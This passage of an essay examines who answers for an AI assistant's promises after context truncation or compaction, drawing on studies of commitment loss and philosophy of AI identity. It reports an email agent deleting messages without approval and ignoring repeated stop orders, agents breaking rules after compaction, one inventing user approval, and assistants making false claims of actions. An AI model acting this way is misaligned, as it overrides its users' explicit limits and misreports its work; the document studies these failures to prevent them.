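- basic tools plus a way to pass requests to human staff.

In half of the runs, the model was also told in plain sentences what its runtime allowed. Each setup had two versions, one with a general assistant and one with a utility company's support agent.

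Four small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, failed in 45.9% of replies when they had no tools and no information about their runtime. An empty commitment appeared in 37.2% of replies and a false action claim in 8.7%. Individual models' failure rates ranged from 35.5% to 59.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4% of replies. In 81.6% it openly declined the request or told users how to get what they wanted themselves, which Tang and colleagues count as a good outcome.

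These figures are for the general assistant. The support agent, which is more like the shop's, failed less often, in 30.6% of the small models' replies. But it made 27.3% of its promises on behalf of colleagues it could not reach, compared with 1.3% for the general assistant.

The comparison between large and small models is imperfect, because GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own. The automatic checker also tended to flag too much. Tang and colleagues compared it with 400 human labels and calculated that, without the likely false alarms, the small models' rate would still be at least 31.5%. The requests in that test were chosen to invite promises. Empty commitments were rare in chat logs from 2023 and 2024, where users seldom asked for anything to happen later.

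Adding a scheduler lowered the small models' failure rate to 14.8%, because it made many of the promises possible to keep. Tang and colleagues also tried three fixes: telling the model the facts about its runtime, giving it a "capability card" with instructions on when to use a tool or decline, and checking each finished reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones. The table gives the changes in percentage points. A needless refusal is one where the assistant declines something it could have done.

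| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Without tools, the assistant could not have met any of the requests, so no refusal counted as needless. Checking and rewriting replies did best overall, although it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points in the setup with memory. It also cannot make the assistant use its scheduler, and only removes the promise of a reminder that the assistant never set.

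### Empty promises and lost ones

An empty promise is already empty when the assistant makes it, so Tang and colleagues can detect it from a single turn and a list of the assistant's tools. A lost promise may have been good at first. If the assistant made it in turn 4 and the software deleted it 40 turns later, nothing in turn 4 would show that this was going to happen.

The waiver at turn 4 would probably pass their test. They never count a promise as empty if it depends on the user's next message, such as "Once you send the file, I'll review it", because the assistant will run again when the user writes. An offer to waive the fee when the customer orders is much the same. The assistant runs again at turn 51, but without the text of its promise. Their test covers memory between conversations, not what the software removes during one.

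Anchoring would protect against this as well. If the assistant had recorded the waiver on the order or sent a ticket to the shop's staff at turn 4, the promise would exist outside the window, where truncation could not remove it. But the study only checks that the assistant called a suitable tool, and a ticket that reads "customer asked about delivery" would be as useless to her as the vague summary.

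Whether a promise is empty also depends on whose promise it is. If the assistant has no tool for changing prices, it could never have waived the $40 fee by itself, but the shop can waive it at any time. If the assistant was speaking for the shop, the shop could keep the promise when it was made and still can when the customer produces her screenshot.

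## Who or what made the earlier statement?

The customer would probably say that "the assistant" promised to waive her delivery fee. The phrase could mean the model's weights, the run of the model that wrote turn 4, the thread, the character she seemed to be talking to, or the whole system the shop put on its website. These last for different lengths of time, so whether the speaker at turn 51 made the promise depends on which of them she means.

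A speaker in this sense need not be conscious. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes chatbots as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behavior as though it held that belief. Chalmers admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has such states.

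### The weights

The case for the weights is that they stay the same throughout the chat, unless the shop changes models.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarizes Chalmers's three reasons for rejecting the model as a candidate. A model in this sense is an abstract function that nobody has to run, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. The second reason matters most for a promise, because promising is supposed to change what the speaker has to do, and the weights are the same before and after turn 4.

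Another problem with treating the weights as the speaker is that many conversations share them. *Position* (2025), a paper on why AI agents differ from ordinary agents, points out that several agents can run on one model, which makes them hard to tell apart. If a rival furniture shop rents the same model, the speaker that promised free delivery would also be the rival's assistant, yet nobody thinks the rival owes the customer $40.

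So the weights help to explain all three statements, and are still present at turn 51 in both versions of the example. But they never contained a record of the 60 days, the waiver or the $1,240, so shortening the conversation removes nothing from them.

### The run that wrote the reply

Perhaps the speaker at turn 4 was just the processing that produced that one reply. The philosopher Jonathan Birch gave the best argument for this view in a 2025 manuscript, *AI Consciousness*, where he wrote that "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event". One step might run in a data center in Vancouver, the next in Virginia and the next in Texas, so usually no single running copy of the model handles the whole conversation. Birch allows that something like a mental state might exist for an instant while the model runs, but he describes the impression of one partner present throughout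 the conversation as a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

Birch considers the reply that the transcript links the steps. He compares this to a patient seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Each doctor leaves notes for the next, but no amount of detail in the notes makes the doctors one person.

On this view, three different speakers made the statements at turns 2, 4 and 6, and all three were gone before the software cut anything. Truncation and compaction therefore make no difference, because the speaker at turn 5 had not made the promise either. An odd consequence is that an assistant that says "60 days" at turn 2 and "30 days" at turn 51 would never have contradicted itself, since no speaker said both. *Position* raises the related difficulty that a single question and answer gives an observer very little by which to identify an agent.

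Beckmann and Butlin reply that Birch overlooks most of what connects the steps. As a model processes each token, it stores intermediate results that later tokens draw on. In Llama 3 70B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens. Some of them carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model wrote any of the line, and steered the wording toward that word.

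A new server usually has to rebuild these results from the transcript. But the same model given the same text gets nearly identical results, so Beckmann and Butlin think the move to Virginia interrupts the continuity without breaking it. Keeling and Street make a similar point about the doctors in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026). If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and habits, the patient could reasonably say she was seeing the same doctor again.

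I find this convincing for a conversation that still has all its turns, but it fails when earlier turns are missing, which is when the customer needs it. After truncation, the model rebuilds its results from a shorter text. It drew on turn 4 when it first wrote turn 20, but now it processes the words of turn 20 without turn 4, so the cut also removes the promise's influence on how the model represents the remaining turns. In the summarized version, the model can rebuild what the first ten turns contributed only from the words "discussed returns, delivery and price".

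### The thread

Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory thread, which runs through whatever hardware and models the service uses. He prefers this account to the "virtual instance", meaning one model as it runs on one conversation, because a service can switch models partway through a chat and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.

Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance. When a conversation switches to a new model, that model cannot use the old one's stored results and has to build its own from the transcript with different weights. If the switch came in the middle of the rhyming line, the new model might end it with "habit" instead of "rabbit". They conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other.

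Chalmers's view gives the better result for commitments. If the shop moved to a cheaper model at turn 30, it could hardly tell the customer that the switch had cancelled her free delivery. But that may be because we think of the shop as the speaker, in which case the example doesn't support either view.

Chalmers, as Congdon quotes him, defines a thread as a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before. One instance succeeds another if the service routes the earlier one's conversational history to it as context. He describes succession as "roughly a 'memory' relation", which suggests that a thread might stop being the same speaker when it loses its memory.

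Whether a thread survives a cut depends on how much of the history has to be passed on. Suppose all of it must be. In the furniture shop's chat, the first cut comes at turn 41, and from then on every new turn pushes out an old one. No reply after turn 40 receives the full history of the reply before it, so each one starts a new thread, and by turn 51 the customer is talking to the twelfth. If she complained at turn 45 and asked a follow-up at turn 46, she would be addressing two different speakers, even though the second still received her complaint.

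A more sensible reading requires only that each step in the thread have a large overlap with the next. The thread then survives gradual truncation, much as Reid's general is linked to the boy through the officer. So the speaker at turn 51 did say "60 days", promise the waiver and give the wrong total, although it no longer has any of those statements in its context. The thread could still end if the software dropped everything except the standing instructions, because nothing would then link the next reply to the earlier ones.

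Compaction is harder to classify. If the software replaced the whole conversation with "discussed returns, delivery and price", the new context would be only weakly connected to the old one. A more detailed summary would make the connection stronger, but the customer either is or is not owed free delivery, and it would be strange if her $40 depended on the length of the summary.

Congdon doubts that threads are real units. He notes that a service could alternate between two models from one token to the next, and he expects the text would still be coherent. He therefore suggests that if threads exist, they exist at the level of single tokens. But then nothing would have made the promise, since "we will waive the fee" spans several tokens.

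### The character

Keeling and Street disagree with Birch about who the speaker is. They argue that the customer is talking to a character that exists in the conversation and is produced jointly by the user and one or more models.

Their argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". A pattern is real if it lets us describe something more efficiently than by listing every detail. The customer can often predict the assistant's next reply by assuming that it wants to help her finish the order and believes she has chosen three items, whereas nobody could predict it by tracking every calculation on the chips. If attributing beliefs and desires to the character gives the best available predictions, then on Dennett's account the character really has those beliefs and desires.

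To show that this isn't just imagination, they compare the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who tried to predict what Wilson thought would have no reason to agree, because Wilson never does anything that could prove either of them wrong. In contrast, users who expect an assistant to refuse a request can test their prediction by making the request.

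Keeling and Street also consider Dungeons & Dragons, in which players predict each other's moves by thinking about what a queen or a bard would want. They do not count the queen as a mind, because the mind of the person playing her already explains everything she does. They hold that a language model has no comparable mind behind the character. The model can therefore change while the character continues, just as several men in turn take over the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*.

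This answers Birch only for readers who accept Dennett's theory, which Keeling and Street adopt for the sake of argument. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, objects that a way of predicting behavior can be useful without picking out a subject of experience. Keeling and Street would largely agree, since they leave open whether characters are conscious. But a speaker may not need to be conscious to make promises.

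At turn 5, the best prediction was that the assistant would leave the delivery fee off the bill. At turn 51, someone who knew about the truncation would expect it to charge the fee, give the return period as 30 days and, if the prices were still in the window, reach $1,420. By Keeling and Street's test, the character no longer believes what it said at turns 2 and 6 or intends what it said at turn 4. But they allow a character to change gradually and remain the same character, so this would be the one that made the statements, and it has forgotten them. The vague summary changes little, except that the assistant might say "as we discussed" before giving the wrong terms. A summary that recorded "returns free for 60 days" would preserve the false belief.

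The customer doesn't know about the cut, so she would wrongly predict free delivery. Keeling and Street place the character in a "shared conversational workspace", but after the cut her screen shows text that is no longer in the model's window, so their theory works best while both sides have the same text.

Beckmann and Butlin discuss two other ways of counting speakers, both based on character, or "persona". On the first, a speaker ends when one persona replaces another, suddenly or gradually, even in the middle of a chat. On the second, one mind is present wherever a given model enacts the same persona. The second has the same problem as identifying the speaker with the weights, because a stranger talking to the same helpful assistant in another chat would be talking to the speaker that promised our customer free delivery.

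### When an assigned character lapses

A character can also disappear while the conversation remains. An AI agent named Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked with its user on the messaging service Discord. In February 2026, the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated why in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*

He first suspected the automatic "heartbeat" messages that regularly prompted the agent to check for tasks. But the agent never failed in 46 tests that kept Paul's description in the standing instructions throughout, including a replay of the original incident. The cause turned out to be the software, which supplied the description when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed, even though all the earlier turns were still there.

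Fraile Navarro then compared 20 sessions in which the software sent the description on every turn with 40 in which it sent the description only on the first. After one to 15 heartbeats, each agent received the user's original greeting. He counted a session as a failure if the agent answered with a heartbeat code, did not recognize that the user was writing to it on Discord, or treated Paul as someone else. None of the sessions with the description on every turn failed, but 37 of the other 40 did. More heartbeats did not make failure more likely.

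Agents that lost the description did not always treat Paul as someone else. None of 20 did so when a conversation with a person, rich in details about Paul, replaced the heartbeats. Restoring the description made agents identify as Paul again within the same conversation in all five cases.

The lapse could also be invisible, since 13 of 37 failed agents went back to chatting normally when the user contradicted them. In follow-up tests, Fraile Navarro asked agents who the user was talking to. Only 1 of the 18 that had recovered in this way still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 that had kept the description. He revised the coding behind both figures after the coders disagreed, but the original coding gave a similar contrast, with none of the 18 recovered agents and 15 of the other 17 speaking as Paul.

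The study covers one model and one software setup, with the heartbeats compressed into a short time. Unlike the heartbeats, the conversation that preserved Paul came from a person, but its content also differed, so it is unclear which difference mattered. An agent's answer when asked who it is may also be a poor guide to how it would treat a commitment, and Fraile Navarro did not test promises.

Still, the result is awkward for anyone who wants the character to hold commitments. Keeling and Street say that when a character changes suddenly, a new one may have replaced it. If Paul had promised something on Monday and a software bug dropped his description on Tuesday, the speaker who made the promise would be gone, and fixing the bug would bring him back. The thread is a better candidate for holding commitments, because the whole history was still passing from one step to the next.

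Although the thread survived, the agent did not treat its history as its own. One agent rejected the user's correction as "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me". If the shop's assistant lost its standing instructions, it might similarly read turn 4 and conclude that someone else had promised the waiver.

Truncation at the furniture shop normally removes the early turns and leaves the instructions in place, but it might still weaken the character somewhat. In a small experiment on the open model Qwen 3 32B, Beckmann and Butlin started from a conversation that had led the model to describe itself as a "ghost in the machine". They altered only the stored results for its own earlier replies, and it then called itself a language model in all ten tries. This suggests that a model picks up its character partly from what it has already written.

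### The whole system

The system that the shop put online includes the model, the standing instructions, the price list and the logs. It is the only candidate that may still contain turn 4 after the cut, so it seems reasonable to count it as the speaker. Doing so also fits Bertina and Shakeri's view that a chatbot's apparent stability comes from the infrastructure around the model.

Khadangi warns that if we draw the boundary widely enough, we can collect almost any set of properties under one name. The log contains the promise and the model writes the refusal, but it doesn't follow that any one thing both remembers the promise and refuses to keep it.

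He objects to inferring that such a system is conscious. The wide boundary seems less suspicious for commitments. If a company has a letter in its filing cabinet that its clerk has never read, we still say that the company made the offer in the letter. A more practical difficulty is that the shop may own the website while a second company runs the model and a third stores the logs, and a customer cannot take a complaint to a collection of equipment.

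The system remains the author of all three statements after either kind of shortening, no matter how much of them the model can still see.

### No subject at all

Some writers think there is nobody to hold responsible. Bertina and Shakeri describe people's reliance on chatbots for advice as "advisory intimacy without a subject". In their view, the user feels understood, but no single subject understands her or intends anything. They also warn that talk of a model's "moral history" risks treating a statistical predictor as a person.

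Khadangi argues that a persona can persist while every process behind it is replaced, so its persistence is no evidence that a subject persists. He proposes that anything that could be a subject of experience must be a continuing physical process that inherits the effects of its own earlier choices. A process rebuilt solely from a detached record does not meet this condition. In his experiments on open models, reconstruction preserved the computational state even though the original process had ended. A chat service that rebuilds everything from stored text would therefore fail his test at turn 5, before any truncation.

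If Khadangi is right, it makes no sense to ask whether the assistant at turn 51 deserves to answer for turn 4. But he uses "liability" in a causal sense and asks readers to set aside its legal meaning, so under his theory someone may still owe the customer something. Bertina and Shakeri move more quickly from the claim that there is no subject to the claim that responsibility is dispersed. I think these claims are separate. A cash machine has no subject inside it, but if it pays out $20 too little, the bank still owes the customer $20.

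### Following the records

The bank does not need a theory of what a cash machine is. It checks the account, the record of the withdrawal and who operates the machine. In the same way, the customer could try to establish a chain of custody, meaning a documented history of who held the record and where it came from:

1. The transcript contains the promise to waive the fee.
2. The shop's log confirms that its software sent those words to her account.
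3. The shop operated the chat at turn 4 and still operates it at turn 51.
4. She placed her order on the strength of that conversation.

None of these steps involves weights, threads or characters, and the chain gives clear answers in cases that are difficult for the other candidates. If the shop changes models or Paul's kind of bug removes the assistant's character, the account, the transcript and the operator stay the same. If the customer pastes the whole chat into a rival shop's assistant, the rival's model can read the promise, but the rival owes her nothing. If she goes back to turn 40 and continues the chat in two browser tabs, both versions are successors of the speaker that made the promise, but the shop owes her one waiver if she places one order.

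The chain does depend on two facts about identity, that she is the account holder and that the shop is still the same company, but passwords and company registers usually establish these well enough. It also requires a reason why the operator should answer for what its software wrote, which the records cannot supply. The law has its own rules for connecting an AI system's acts to people and companies, and one could also argue that a shop that invites customers to rely on a chat should answer for what it says.

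With that premise, we can use the chain to identify who should correct the 60-day figure and the total, and who should honor the waiver. We can't use it to establish blame, which depends on what someone knew and chose, and on when an act counts as a person's own. The chain also depends on the records surviving. If the shop has deleted its log, it can claim that the customer edited her screenshot, even if the screenshot shows exactly what the assistant wrote.

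## How often does a summary drop what was agreed, and what happens next?

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email. In her account, quoted in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process.

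Yue's screenshot shows the agent running commands to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a list of messages to keep. She asked at 6:00 pm what it was doing, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The commands continued, and she could not stop them from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

She then asked the agent whether it remembered that it was not supposed to act until she approved. It replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It apologized for trashing and archiving hundreds of emails and said it had added a new rule to its memory: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute.

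### What rests on Yue's account

The screenshots support the deletions and the orders to stop, but they do not establish what caused the deletions. The press reports quote Yue but not the summary that OpenClaw wrote, so the claim that compaction removed her instruction is her own diagnosis. She wasn't sure of it. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but may have missed one.

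Accounts of the damage also differ. The agent mentioned hundreds of emails, but Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which relies on a single press report, says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

Compaction cannot explain everything that happened, because the orders from 6:01 onward were new and something else must have kept the agent going. The apology doesn't confirm Yue's diagnosis either. Her question restated the rule, so the agent could have answered "Yes, I remember" without any other record of it. If it did still have the instruction, compaction had not removed it.

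### Repeating the incident in a test inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause such deletions. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest which emails to delete but not to act until told. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and used OpenClaw's prompt for writing summaries. The software compacted the conversation once, at 100,000 tokens. After that, a scripted user sent only messages like "Continue" or "Keep going" and never approved a deletion.

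Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of them.

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%). In the 75 sessions where the summary lost the rule, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37%). These percentages are rough because the sessions came from just 20 conversations. Wang and colleagues continued each conversation in five ways from the same summary.

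Losing the rule made deletions much more likely, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions when the user repeated the rule in the first message after compaction. In one of these sessions, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### How many instructions survive

The inbox experiment used only one instruction, so Wang and colleagues wrote 15 "side constraints" to test more. These are user instructions about how to do a task that continue to apply later in the conversation, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" or a request for metric units. They inserted each constraint into the user's first message in 150 long conversations, 50 of each of three kinds. They then compacted the conversations and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each summary still contained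 the constraint. GPT-5.4 agreed with a human on all 50 summaries that both checked.

On average, 17% of the constraints survived. The table gives the percentages for some of the methods. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
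| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The 17% average depends heavily on which methods it includes. GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, kept about half of the constraints across its six results, although its conversations were more than twice as long. The other methods, two of which do not write summaries, kept about 6%.

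Chat did worst in most rows, but Wang and colleagues made each chat long enough by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics. An instruction from the first conversation would look out of date by the last, even to a careful human summarizer. The furniture shop's conversation about one sofa, one armchair and one table should be easier to summarize.

In the tool-use conversations, the best methods kept about 90% of constraints when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long, and far fewer at 100,000. The summaries hardly grew with the conversation. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens for the short conversations and 631 for the long ones, so it had to fit ten times as much material into nearly the same space. The furniture shop's window of 8,000 tokens is close to the shorter length, where the methods kept more constraints.

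Its three statements are less favorably placed, because the return period, the waiver and the total all come in the first six turns. With the same model and prompt, summaries kept 36% of the constraints from the start of a long tool-use conversation, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Wang and colleagues think this is because the latest turns are closest to the request for a summary.

Users can make a summary somewhat more likely to keep a constraint by calling it important or repeating it. Calling it important raised its survival rate from 24% to 38% in one comparison, while the benefit of repetition leveled off after about 30 repeats. But a customer who already has a clear promise has no reason to keep repeating it.

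### Effective retention

A constraint may survive in a summary without affecting what the model does. A model may also happen to comply with one that is gone. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the model a question with two possible responses, one of which followed the constraint, and calculated "effective retention":

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) ÷ (best compliance − compliance without the constraint)

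"Best compliance" is the rate when the constraint comes between the summary and the question. With gpt-oss-120b and Anthropic's prompt in the tool-use conversations, the model chose the compliant response 46.1% of the time without the constraint, 58.5% after compaction and 98.3% at best. After compaction, the constraint therefore raised compliance by 12.4 percentage points out of a possible 52.2, an effective retention of 23.8%. A retention of 100% would mean that compaction did not weaken the instruction, and 0% would mean that the instruction had no effect after compaction.

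The same model complied only 65.1% of the time when it had the whole conversation, including the constraint in the first message. By the same formula, that is about 36%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the conversation's length rather than compaction. Keeping only the last five turns also scored 4.6%, although it preserved almost none of the constraints, so a few points of any score may be unrelated to retention.

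A larger context window would not by itself make the furniture shop's assistant honor its promise, because the model could have turn 4 in its input and still charge the fee.

### When the summary causes the violation

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) used shorter conversations, where length was much less of a problem. Each of nine tasks gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company or never spending more than $100. The agent then did routine work before getting a request that would break the rule. Chen ran every task three times on each of seven models and checked the action the agent tried to take.

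No model broke the rule while it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when nobody had stated a rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen then had three other models judge whether the rule had survived in 81 of the summaries, and took the majority view. The agent broke the rule in 40% of the 63 runs where it was missing from the summary, and in none of the 18 runs where it had survived.

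Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of safety norms, such as not deleting a live database, by only 6 points, and models tend to refuse to break those norms anyway. The $40 waiver is arbitrary too, and nothing in a model's training would lead it to waive this customer's fee once the summary had dropped the promise.

When Chen cut the length limit for summaries from 300 words to 15, the share that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The shop's summary, "discussed returns, delivery and price", is five words long, well under the lower limit.

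Chen had each of three models continue from its own summaries and from those written by the other two, to separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the agent. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent broke a company rule, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
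| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM looked safe when it worked from its own summaries, but broke the rule in more than half of its runs when it worked from another model's. Claude's rate of breaking the rule fell from 47% to 7% when GLM wrote the summary. Chen concludes that the summarizer causes the failure, not the agent. That is a little too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries one agent broke the rule in 93% of runs and another in 33%. Averaged over the table, changing the summarizer moved the rate by up to 51 percentage points, and changing the agent moved it by up to 26.

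Chen also edited the summaries. GLM broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen added the rule back to the same summary. It never broke the rule in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens. This is better evidence that the omission caused the violations than anything available about Yue's inbox, but 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out the length effect that Wang and colleagues found at 100,000 tokens.

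Where a rule was stated also mattered. Compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rules came from a user's message, but not when the same rules were in the operator's standing instructions, which the software preserved. So the furniture shop's 30-day policy should survive every compaction, but the 60-day claim may be lost.

### Real coding sessions

Wang and colleagues inserted their constraints artificially, and Chen always followed the rule with a request that would break it. Salle and colleagues also studied 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. They used a model to find 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied when it occurred.

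The summaries kept 81% of these constraints, compared with 17%. The agents were different, and many of the constraints described the product itself, so a summary of the work would naturally mention them. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of the limits on what the agent could do or change. A second judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, with a similar pattern.

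The waiver resembles the instructions that summaries dropped more often. A summary written to help an assistant finish selling a sofa needs to include the sofa, the price and the customer's address. The assistant can complete the order without knowing about the waiver, but it will charge the wrong amount.

Repeated compaction makes such losses worse. Salle and colleagues also gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, which the agents' summaries had to carry forward. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth nearly all, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Models varied a great deal, with GPT-5.3-Codex omitting an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

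It is less clear how often these losses led to violations. On the programming task, agents broke a rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases where the summary had dropped it and 0.3% where the summary had kept it. In the real sessions, they violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 usually broke its first rule before any compaction, so forgetting could not have caused those violations.

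These figures are compatible with Chen's 40%, because a dropped constraint does harm only if it is needed later, and half of those dropped in the real sessions never came up again. The return period matters only if the customer wants to send something back, but the waiver is certain to come up, since the shop must either charge her for delivery or not. Chen's tasks are therefore probably the better guide for the waiver.

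### Keeping rules outside the summary

Asking for better summaries helps only partly. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to Anthropic's prompt telling the summarizer to preserve every continuing constraint the user had set. In the chat conversations, this raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, both open models. A shop that tells its summarizer to list every promise should still check that the summary includes them.

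Storing the constraints separately worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a list. The software then attached the list, unsummarized, after each summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of conversation, and the model then complied 93% to 96% of the time. Reading all the user's messages in a 100,000-token conversation took at most 13 seconds in total.

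Chen's version, called constraint pinning, puts the rule back word for word after every compaction. It reduced violations from 30% to zero and used about 47 tokens. It did not make agents overcautious. In a separate test, they completed 99% of the permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was just left in the full conversation. Pinning requires a rule that the software can identify and quote, which would be easy for "no delivery fee on this order" but harder for something the two sides had only implied.

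Another option is to stop relying on the model to remember. In the inbox experiment, the delete tool ran as soon as the agent called it. If the tool had required the user to click to confirm, the agent could not have deleted anything without approval, even if it forgot the rule. Similarly, recording the waiver on the order at turn 4 would preserve it even if the model forgot it.

### Fault when the summarizer causes the loss

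If people can be to blame for harm caused by their earlier design choices, these studies help identify which choice caused it. Chen's crossed table shows that two companies using the same agent model could get very different results if they chose different summarizers. If the shop's assistant refuses the waiver because the summary omitted it, the main fault is with whoever chose and configured the summarizer, which may be the shop or a supplier.

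The shop can test this in a particular case by doing what Chen did with GLM. It could run turn 51 a hundred times with the actual summary, and another hundred with "promised to waive the $40 delivery fee" added to it. If the assistant charges the fee 95 times in the first set and twice in the second, the omission explains the refusal. If it still charges the fee 60 times in the second set, the assistant often ignores promises even when the summary includes them, and a better summarizer would not solve the problem.

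By October 2026, all three studies had reported that summaries lose instructions, so a company using them could hardly call such a loss unforeseeable. Retention ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the model, the prompt and the kind of conversation, so a company can't learn from the studies how much its own summarizer loses. That makes it harder to excuse a company that never ran a test.

Fault is divided differently in Yue's case because she installed the agent herself. The AI Incident Database lists her both as a deployer of the system and as someone it harmed, and names OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, among the developers. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that she gave her instruction only in the chat, and that it would have survived compaction if it had been in the agent's memory file. She called this a "rookie mistake"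 and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. That inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, so more testing on it would not have revealed the problem.

This doesn't mean users should generally bear the blame. Fortune (2026) asked what hope there was for everyone else if even someone in Yue's position had trouble with compaction. A developer who lets an agent delete email without a separate approval step relies on every user to know which instructions will survive compaction. The furniture shop's customer has even less control than Yue had, because she didn't install the assistant, she can't edit its memory file, and the shop may never tell her that the assistant summarizes the chat. She is hardly at fault if she doesn't repeat the promise before turn 51.

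### The assistant's own promises and mistakes

All three studies measure whether an assistant keeps following its instructions. None measures what happens to the assistant's own promises, claims or errors, which is what the customer needs to know. That omission is reasonable in studies of instructions. Salle and colleagues told their model never to extract a constraint that only the agent had stated, and Wang and colleagues told theirs not to extract constraints from the assistant's messages.

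As a result, the list that preserved more than 90% of users' constraints would probably omit the waiver. The model that builds the list also receives the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret requests like "do that going forward". It might therefore have recorded the waiver if the customer had answered turn 4 with "Yes, please leave the fee off whatever I order", but a reply of "Great, thanks" would have contained no instruction to record.

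An assistant's promises may survive less often than users' instructions. The Pi prompt covers requirements "mentioned by user", and the prompt that Salle and colleagues used covers "key user requests". Neither specifically covers the assistant's promises, but both include important decisions, and a summarizer could count a waived fee as one. The 60-day claim and the $1,240 total might survive more often than the promise, because they look like useful facts.

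Existing methods would need only small changes to measure this. A researcher could insert a promise, a false claim or a wrong total into one of the assistant's early replies, compact the conversation, and check whether the summary still contained it. The researcher would then ask the assistant to act on it. If it was a promise, the assistant should keep it or pass it to someone who can. Repeating a false claim or a wrong total from the summary would be a failure, so the researcher would have to count how often the assistant corrected the mistake and told the user it had made it.

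## What should an assistant say when shown a statement it can no longer see?

At turn 51 the furniture shop's customer writes, "You promised to waive the delivery fee." She is right, but the assistant can't know that because the software has dropped turn 4. The same sentence could come from a customer who misread an answer, is thinking of another shop's chat, or made the promise up.

### Four possible replies

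An assistant that says "I didn't promise that" is making a claim about turns it cannot see, and if the customer is right, the denial costs her $40. "I have no record of that promise" is true but nearly as bad. People usually say this after searching records that would show the promise, so she will take it as evidence that there wasn't one.

A model may also deny the promise because it has no sign that any text is missing. If its input begins at turn 11, that turn looks like the start of the conversation. The shop can prevent this by having the software insert a notice that earlier turns have been removed.

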